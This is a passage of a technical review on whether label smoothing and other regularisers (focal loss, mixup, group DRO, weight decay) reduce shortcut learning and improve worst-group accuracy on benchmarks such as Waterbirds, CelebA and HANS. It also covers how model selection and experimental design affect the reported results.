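Targeted smoothing depends on finding the right examples, and a teacher model's confidence is a poor way to find them. On FEVER, He and colleagues found that their teacher was more than 90% confident on over 90% of ordinary test examples and about 80% of symmetric-set examples. A confidence threshold of 0.9 therefore flags most examples of both kinds.

A model can be confident simply because an example is easy. A sharp close-up of a gull may get a confidence of 0.99 because of its bill, and smoothing its label weakens what the model learns about that core feature. A teacher that had memorised the minority pictures would probably be confident about waterbirds on land too, so SoftLE would smooth them as much as the majority.

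Stopping the teacher early would reduce memorisation, but it helps only if the teacher learns the shortcut before the core feature. Joshi and colleagues found that methods that infer groups from a model's behaviour work less well when the model learns the shortcut slowly.

A biased model built by hand avoids these problems but misses any shortcut that nobody has thought of. In *MiMu* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues also warn that removing a known shortcut can make a model depend more on a stronger one. In a follow-up, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020), Utama's team replaced the hand-built model with a shallow one that needs no list of shortcuts. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) combines two measurements into a shortcut degree for each example and uses it to soften a teacher model's output.

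Other kinds of correction also tend to work less well when they rely on automatic detection. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares several methods with true group labels and with labels from an automatic detector. Scores were generally lower with the detector's labels, both on average and in the worst group. None of these methods uses smoothing, but a targeted smoother would have to work with the same kind of detection errors.

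### Uniform smoothing at the same average strength

A fair test of targeting would hold the average smoothing fixed and change only which examples receive it. Neither He and colleagues nor Utama and colleagues ran this test, but Utama and colleagues came close. They trained a student on the teacher's unscaled output, which softens the targets without regard to the shortcut. This student scored 64.4% on HANS, compared with 61.1% for plain training and 69.1% for the full method, so about 40% of the gain did not depend on targeting. The rest could come from the choice of examples or from stronger softening, because the scaled targets were also softer on average.

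In *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing*, Li, Dasarathy and Berisha (2020) keep the average amount of smoothing fixed but vary it across the training data. They cluster the data, estimate how much the classes overlap in each cluster, and apply more smoothing where the overlap is greater. They report better results than uniform smoothing on synthetic data and standard benchmarks such as CIFAR-100, but they did not test shortcut groups.

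Their rule could even work against minority groups. If it sorted Waterbirds by background, land scenes would show less overlap than water scenes, because exceptions are rarer on land. It would therefore smooth land scenes less, even though the shortcut is more reliable there. It would also smooth majority and minority pictures within each cluster equally.

### Masking the shortcut instead

*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a later method that shares an author with SoftLE, changes the training examples instead of the labels. It finds the words that most influence a prediction, hides them in some examples, and trains the model to give similar answers with and without them. The more easily a second model can guess the label from those words alone, the more often DBR hides them. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.6%, slightly above SoftLE's 68.1%, and ordinary MNLI accuracy stayed at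 84.5%.

Masking can also hide words that the model should rely on. In a film review, the most influential word may be "excellent", which is a good reason to call the review positive. DBR reduces the damage by hiding words only some of the time. When it always hid them, accuracy on the first symmetric FEVER set was 55.1%, the same as with plain training.

All of these language results come from fine-tuning fairly small models such as BERT. According to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), researchers rarely fine-tune large language models to remove shortcuts and mostly try to correct the shortcuts when the model is used.

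## How does label smoothing compare with other regularisers on group benchmarks?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds or CelebA for a range of smoothing strengths. The large comparisons of other methods leave out label smoothing. Han, Liang and colleagues (2023) report results for about twenty methods in *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift*. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) lists eight that work without knowledge of the shortcut, among them mixup and focal loss. Li, Evtimov and colleagues test five general-purpose augmentations and regularisers in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*.

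Zhao and colleagues considered label smoothing for MiMu, their method for data with several shortcuts, but rejected it. MiMu trains a source model and then a second model that partly imitates it, and they cite Müller and colleagues' finding that teacher models trained with label smoothing lose information that student models need. Shen and colleagues had disputed how general that finding is. The finding is also about teaching other models, so it gives no reason to expect a classifier trained with label smoothing to do badly on minority groups.

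The closest result to a direct comparison is for confidence regularisation, a method from Utama and colleagues that softens a teacher's output more on examples where the shortcut works. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compares it with other methods on BERT, with five runs each. On HANS, a test set where the word-overlap shortcut fails, it scored 71.9%, against 62.4% for plain training and 71.8% to 72.5% for three methods that use inferred or known groups. On the minority groups of CivilComments, it scored 67.2%, against 63.5% for plain training and 69.5% to 69.9% for the same three methods. Targeted softening can therefore roughly match established methods on one text task and fall somewhat behind on another. Uniform smoothing, which softens all labels equally whether or not the shortcut works, could do much worse.

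### Regularisers that need no group labels

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class, so examples the classifier already gets right count for less. Like label smoothing, it removes most of the reward for large margins, but the two differ on misclassified examples. The table shows how strongly four losses push a two-class margin upwards; a negative number means training lowers the margin. The loss in the last row, which Zhao and colleagues chose in place of label smoothing, adds the squared error of the predicted probabilities to cross-entropy. The two terms have equal weight here.

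| Loss | Margin −2 | Margin 2 | Margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.018 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.831 | 0.069 | −0.032 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 1.077 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| Cross-entropy plus squared error | 1.251 | 0.169 | 0.019 |

Good results for focal loss are weak evidence for label smoothing. When the classifier mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, focal loss gives that example a larger gradient than plain training does, while label smoothing gives it a smaller one. Focal loss also has no ideal margin, unlike label smoothing. It has little effect on an example once the margin is comfortable, but it never reduces the margin, so it doesn't make margins equal.

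Mixup has no obvious reason to help on Waterbirds. Blending 70% of a gull on water with 30% of a woodpecker among trees gives a picture whose background is 70% water, so the background predicts the blended label as well as it predicted the original ones. With only 5% of pictures in the minority groups, which are the exceptions to this pattern, about 90% of random pairs contain no exception. Chidambaram and Ge's theorem that mixup favours consistent features, just as label smoothing does, also gives no reason to expect an improvement.

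The choice of which images to blend can change mixup's worst-group accuracy. LISA blends images that share a label but come from different groups, or that share a background but have different labels. A gull on water blended with a gull in a forest keeps the full label "waterbird", while its background combines water and forest. Han and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 89.2% for LISA and 56.2% for ordinary mixup. Unlike ordinary mixup, LISA needs group labels for the training data.

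Class balancing gives both classes equal total weight, either by repeating examples of the rarer class or by weighting them more heavily in the loss. It needs only the class labels. LaBonte and colleagues describe it as a way to raise worst-group accuracy without group labels, but they also found its effects more varied than earlier work had suggested. The group sizes show one reason:

| Scene or person | Share with the label, original data | Share after class balancing |
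|---|---|---|
| Land scenes showing waterbirds | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| Water scenes showing waterbirds | 85.2% | 95.0% |
| Blond men, among men | 2.0% | 10.6% |
| Blond women, among women | 24.2% | 64.6% |

On Waterbirds, balancing makes a land background weaker evidence for a landbird and a water background stronger evidence for a waterbird. This should help accuracy on waterbirds on land but may hurt it on landbirds on water. On CelebA, balancing makes blond hair less rare among men, but it also makes being a woman predictive of "blond", which it wasn't before. Women without blond hair, the largest group in the original data, become exceptions to this new correlation.

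Spectral decoupling and the other margin-control losses that Puli and colleagues tested also belong in this category. Early stopping is the simplest option. It uses the weights saved at an epoch before the network has memorised the exceptions. It is usually combined with weight decay, for which the evidence is mixed and is discussed in a separate section below.

### Methods that infer or use groups

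Just Train Twice infers the minority group from a first model's mistakes, whereas group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses known groups. Group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises the weight of whichever currently has the highest loss, so training concentrates on that group. This depends on differences in loss between groups, which vanish once a large network fits every training image. They also vanish under label smoothing, where every group's loss settles at 0.199 (for ε = 0.1) instead of zero.

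Last-layer retraining assumes that an ordinary network has learned to recognise birds but gives the background too much weight in its final decision. It freezes the earlier layers and trains a new final layer on data with equal numbers of examples from every group. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* notes that the method requires group labels for the balancing data, while group DRO requires them throughout training.

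Balancing the groups before training is simpler still. One version discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 pictures per group, or 224 of the original 4,795, which removes the shortcut but also discards 95% of the data. Even so, *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Joshi and colleagues, reports that group balancing can beat more elaborate methods when all are evaluated the same way.

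Han and colleagues' own method, reweighted mixup, combines blending with group weights. Each example in a blend counts in proportion to its share multiplied by its weight. If a landbird on land has a weight of 1 and a waterbird on land a weight of 10, a blend of 70% landbird and 30% waterbird gets a target of 3 / 3.7, or 81%, for "waterbird". The weights come from the group sizes if those are known, and otherwise from how often a first model misclassified each example over many epochs of training.

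The table gives their results for ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. Each cell shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Groups in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Not used | 97.0% / 63.7% | 94.9% / 47.8% |
| Focal loss | Not used | 87.0% / 73.1% | 88.4% / 72.1% |
| Mixup | Not used | 81.0% / 56.2% | 95.8% / 46.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Inferred | 93.6% / 86.0% | 88.0% / 81.1% |
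| Reweighted mixup | Inferred | 93.0% / 90.0% | 90.1% / 85.3% |
| Weighting by group | Known | 95.1% / 88.0% | 92.9% / 83.3% |
| Group DRO | Known | 91.8% / 90.6% | 92.1% / 87.2% |
| Reweighted mixup | Known | 93.5% / 91.6% | 91.3% / 90.6% |

These numbers don't form a reliable ranking. Han and colleagues copied most of the baselines from earlier papers, which had their own tuning, but tuned their own method with an automatic search. They had no standard deviations to copy for Just Train Twice. It is still plausible that methods using some group information do better than those using none, since they lead by more than ten points on Waterbirds and nine on CelebA.

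Mixup's 81.0% average on Waterbirds is probably the unweighted share of correct answers on the test set, where half the pictures are from minority groups. The usual weighted average gives those groups so little weight that a score of 81.0% would require many mistakes on majority-group pictures. Lim and colleagues got an unweighted average of about 82% with an ordinary network.

Focal loss raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 24 points and lowered average accuracy by 6.5 points. In a population like the training set, that would mean about 340 more blond men classified correctly but more than 10,000 additional mistakes overall. A general shift towards answering "blond" could produce this pattern without any change in how much the network relies on gender. The table doesn't give the accuracy of every group, so we can't tell from it whether this happened or the network came to rely less on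 gender.

### Blending away the shortcut in text

Korakakis and colleagues' own method, InterpoLL, blends internal representations instead of inputs. A small model labels the training data, and InterpoLL treats the examples that model gets wrong as the minority. For each majority example, InterpoLL then draws a minority example with the same label and mixes in up to half of the minority example's representation. The label stays the same, and the minority examples stay unmixed. For example, an "entailment" pair whose sentences share most of their words might take on features of an entailment pair whose sentences share few, so word overlap becomes a less reliable cue.

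On HANS, InterpoLL scored 75.6%, compared with 69.3% for ordinary mixup and 72.2% for LISA. On the CivilComments minority, it scored 73.9%, compared with 66.9% for mixup and 70.7% for LISA. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples was 84.6%, almost the same as the 84.9% of plain training. Mixup improved accuracy on HANS by seven points, although it did not help on Waterbirds or CelebA in Han and colleagues' table. A regulariser's effect on pictures with a pasted background may not carry over to text.

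One of the InterpoLL robustness tests looks wrong. With 5% of the training labels flipped, the accuracy of plain training on ordinary MNLI examples reportedly fell from 84.9% to 41.8%. Such a small amount of noise shouldn't halve accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still scored 80.4% with 20% of its labels flipped. InterpoLL's large advantage under noise, where it scored 64.8%, therefore deserves little weight.

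A more useful test measured how easily a simple probe could read the shortcut from each model's representations. For word overlap, the score was 2.9 with plain training, 2.7 with InterpoLL and 4.5 with confidence regularisation, where higher means easier to read. Confidence regularisation thus left the shortcut easier to read than plain training did, even though it improved accuracy on HANS by almost ten points. Softer targets can evidently change how a model uses a shortcut without removing it from the model's representations.

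### When weight penalties suppress the core feature

A penalty on weights doesn't distinguish shortcuts from core features, so it shrinks the weights on both. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies this in a linear model with three kinds of input: core features identified in advance, core features not identified, and shortcuts. It mainly compares an L1 penalty, which applies to the absolute values of the weights, with an L2 penalty, which applies to their squares and is the usual form of weight decay.

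An L1 penalty favours whichever features need less total weight. Suppose the shortcut equals 0.8 times one core feature plus 0.8 times another. One unit of weight on the shortcut can then replace 0.8 units on each core feature, which reduces the total from 1.6 to 1, so an L1 penalty on all three weights favours the shortcut. If the two coefficients add up to less than 1, the replacement increases the total weight, and the penalty favours the core features.

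Standardising every input to the same variance does not seem to stop L1 from favouring the shortcut, although Hong and colleagues conclude that it does. They claim that it makes the two numbers add up to exactly 1. But for two uncorrelated features of unit variance, the squares of the numbers add up to 1, so the numbers themselves add up to as much as 1.41 and L1 favours the shortcut. This fits their own simulation, in which L1 gave the shortcut the weight that belonged to two unidentified core features even though the inputs were standardised.

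They also state that an L2 penalty can only reduce the weight on a shortcut, but it can increase individual weights. For example, a core feature might determine the label exactly while a shortcut is a noisy copy of it, with noise of the same variance as the feature. Without a penalty, least squares gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut 0. With an L2 penalty of strength 1, the weights become 0.4 and 0.2. The model now relies partly on the shortcut because the L2 penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large one. In Hong and colleagues' simulation, L2 also increased the model's dependence on the shortcut when the shortcut overlapped with unidentified core features.

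The L1 and L2 penalties worked in a linear model when the shortcut overlapped only with identified core features, which they did not penalise. The model could then drop the shortcut with no downside. The penalties did not work in a small neural network under the same condition.

On real data, the outcome depended on the same kind of overlap. With coloured digits, a suitable penalty removed most of the shortcut. With MNLI sentences, where the shortcut was a negation word, penalties above 0.01 reduced the shortcut's weight but also made predictions worse. With intensive-care records, used to predict length of stay, the penalties largely failed because Hong and colleagues had generated the shortcuts from the answer. They recommend testing a range of penalty strengths and looking for another method if the results are very sensitive to the strength.

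Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, give weight decay a more optimistic role. They propose that a network first reaches a shortcut solution with large weights and that weight decay then slowly shrinks it towards a core-feature solution with smaller ones. The delay should be proportional to

ln(V_shortcut / V_core) / (learning rate × weight decay),

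where V is the squared size of the weights in each solution. With too little decay the network never leaves the shortcut, and with too much it learns nothing.

This argument holds only if the shortcut solution is the larger one. Sagawa and colleagues, and Puli and colleagues, studied cases where it is the smaller one, so weight decay favours it. Truong and Truong's definition makes the shortcut solution larger, but they describe it as smaller when they explain why training finds it first.

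The experiments partly support the idea that an intermediate strength of weight decay works best. The main one adds a coloured border to CIFAR-10 pictures, with a colour that matches the class 95% of the time, and tests on pictures without borders. A ResNet-18 scored 73.9% with a weight decay of 0.01, 78.1% with 0.1 and 74.7% with 1.0, although each figure seems to come from a single run. According to the text, a smaller network scored 58% to 69% with weak decay and 55% to 58% with intermediate decay, but according to a figure caption, its accuracy peaked in the intermediate range. Weight size also predicted accuracy poorly. Two versions of the ResNet-18 with different normalisation layers both lost about two thirds of their squared weight size, but one scored 78.1% and the other 50.5%.

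In Truong and Truong's experiments on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at all six strengths of weight decay. They trained a small network from scratch, and it probably never learned what a waterbird looks like, so weight decay could not lead it to a solution based on the bird itself. Their CelebA task used smiling as the label and blond hair as the shortcut, unlike the usual version. On that task, worst-group accuracy fell slightly as weight decay increased, from 89.1% to 87.0%.

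Weight decay can also hide the effects of an experiment's other variables. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tests methods that guide a model with masks marking parts of the input, and varies how many training examples have a mask. For the methods that also regularised the weights, worst-group accuracy hardly changed with the number of masks and depended much more on weight decay.

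### More than one shortcut

Waterbirds has one obvious shortcut, but real photographs may have several, so Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study that case. Each picture shows a city car or a country car on a city or country background, with an object such as a fireplug or a cow beside it. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training pictures, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

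Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects that last 0.25%, so Li and colleagues also measured how far accuracy drops when only the background is unusual and when only the object is. They found that methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts often reduced one drop but increased the other.

The two-feature example from the discussion of consistent features can be extended to show how this happens. Take a core feature with a noise variance of 1 and two independent shortcuts, each right 95% of the time, and treat label smoothing as squared error around a margin of 2.94. The best weights are:

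| Training | Core feature | Background | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts available | 0.28 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Background removed | 0.47 | 0 | 2.22 |

Now consider a city car with a cow beside it on a city street. With both shortcuts available, the street cancels the cow and the core feature decides, which gives about 84% accuracy if the noise is normal. With the background removed, nothing cancels the cow and accuracy falls below 0.1%. The model relies slightly more on the car than before, but it does far worse on these pictures. (Because squared error exaggerates the effect of ordinary smoothing, the real change at ε = 0.1 should be smaller.)

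Li and colleagues also discovered a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and networks use it to identify cartons. When they added a similar watermark to every validation picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Accuracy fell less with general-purpose augmentation, by 18.6 points with mixup and 14.8 with CutMix. Training on pictures with altered textures, which is meant to reduce reliance on texture, also limited the overall drop, to 17.3 points, though from a lower starting accuracy. But it increased reliance on the watermark as measured on cartons, where the watermark gives the right answer. Adding the watermark raised carton accuracy by 52 points after texture training, compared with 40 points after ordinary training.

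Zhao and colleagues also used watermarks. They gave each class of ImageNet-9, a nine-class set of photographs, its own watermark word and trained a large vision transformer. They then tested it on pictures whose background, watermark or both came from the wrong class.

| Training | Wrong background | Wrong watermark | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| Mixup | 76.8% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
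| Spectral decoupling | 77.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| Calibration loss alone | 79.5% | 80.7% | 77.9% |
| Full MiMu | 80.2% | 80.4% | 78.7% |

The calibration loss, which replaced label smoothing, combines cross-entropy and squared error. Full MiMu then trains the second model with random parts of its attention masked, so that it has to use more of the image.

Spectral decoupling matched plain training to four decimal places on two of these tests and on ordinary pictures. The penalty was probably so weak that it changed almost no predictions, in which case the result is little evidence about the effect of limiting margins. The calibration loss did raise accuracy, even though it rewards full confidence in correct answers, which suggests that a loss can help against shortcuts without limiting margins. But on PAWS question pairs that share most of their words and are not duplicates, the calibration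 loss alone scored 21.0%, below plain training's 23.2%. Full MiMu scored 54.6% on those pairs, while its accuracy on the true duplicates fell from 85.2% to 69.8%. Zhao and colleagues do not report the variation between runs for any of these results.

### How model selection can outweigh the regulariser

Plain training of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 reached 60.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group in Sagawa and colleagues' results and 85.5% in those of Idrissi and colleagues. This 25.5-point difference is more than twice focal loss's nine-point gain over plain training.

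Much of the range in reported results comes from how researchers choose the final model. Minority groups have little effect on average validation accuracy, so choosing by that measure tends to favour a model that relies on the background. Choosing by worst-group validation accuracy selects whichever settings happened to suit the minority, but it requires group labels for the validation set, even when the training method uses none.

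A regulariser described as needing no group labels still relies on them if researchers choose its settings by worst-group validation accuracy. The Waterbirds validation set contains 599 labelled minority images (466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land), more than the 240 that group DRO uses in training.

This selection method is still standard. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) chooses the settings and the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) tunes once for worst-group accuracy and again for average accuracy, so the two numbers it reports for a method can come from different models. A reader who assumes they describe one model will underestimate what the method sacrifices.

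Methods vary a lot in how much they lose without group labels for tuning. Reweighted mixup lost only 1.1 points on Waterbirds and 0.7 on CelebA when Han and colleagues selected by average accuracy instead. However, they describe changing only which epoch's model they kept, so the remaining settings may still reflect the group labels. In Puli and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, plain training lost 15 points without group labels for tuning, and Just Train Twice lost 22.

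Small validation groups make model selection noisy. With 133 waterbirds on land and a true accuracy of 80%, the sampling error is about 3.5 points. Among 50 equally good models with independent errors, the top scorer would typically score almost eight points above its true accuracy. Real models share many of their errors, so the effect is smaller, but a method that gets more attempts still has an unfair advantage.

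### A fair test of label smoothing

A convincing experiment would vary the smoothing strength and hold everything else equal. On a two-class benchmark, strengths of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.66 would cover ideal margins from unlimited down to about 0.7, the margin that the best plain CelebA run of Puli and colleagues seems to have reached. Every strength would need the same grid of learning rates, weight decays and stopping points, because the best weight decay may change with smoothing. Mixup and CutMix would have to be off. The network should also be pretrained without label smoothing, since otherwise even the "unsmoothed" baseline would have had some.

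Comparisons should report results under three ways of choosing hyperparameters: by worst-group validation accuracy, by average validation accuracy, and using one fixed set throughout. If smoothing helps only under the first, a developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't rely on it.

Most papers underestimate how much the number of runs matters. In Han and colleagues' table, the worst-group accuracy of plain training has a standard deviation of 1.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.7 on CelebA. Detecting a true difference of three points at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power would take about 7 runs per setting on Waterbirds and 24 on CelebA. More runs would not remove the uncertainty from having only 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, because every run is tested on the same 180.

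Some controls would show why accuracy changed:

- **Accuracy for every group.** A shift towards "blond" helps blond men and hurts everyone without blond hair. Tuning the decision threshold in the same way for every smoothing strength would remove this effect.
- **A training set with balanced groups.** If smoothing raises accuracy just as much when the background is uninformative, the gain on the original data has nothing to do with the shortcut.
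- **Last-layer retraining after each run.** Zhou and colleagues found that smoothing removed information that a new linear classifier could have used. A smoothed network might match a plain one at first and then do worse after retraining.

The two main theories also make different predictions, which researchers could test with Waterbirds because its images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. One version of the dataset would paste 95% of the birds in each class onto one fixed background, and another would use thousands of different backgrounds in the same proportions. Chidambaram and Ge's argument implies that smoothing should do more harm, or less good, in the first version. The equal-margin argument of Puli and colleagues implies that smoothing should help in both, provided the network's bird features are already consistent enough.

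Label errors need to be tested separately because smoothing affects how strongly a network fits mislabelled pictures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. Testing smoothing on both the original and corrected versions would show whether a gain comes from resisting wrong labels. Jo and colleagues use two noise settings, one with label flips spread evenly and one with flips only in the minority groups. Testing smoothing in both settings would show whether it also weakens the fit to correctly labelled exceptions.

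The comparison also needs benchmarks with more than two classes. Joshi and colleagues criticise Waterbirds and CelebA for having only two classes and shortcuts that networks learn very early, and they found that more classes make it harder to improve worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy. The number of classes also matters directly for label smoothing, because the same smoothing strength restricts logits much more when there are few classes. We could therefore infer little about ImageNet from a result on Waterbirds at the same standard strength.
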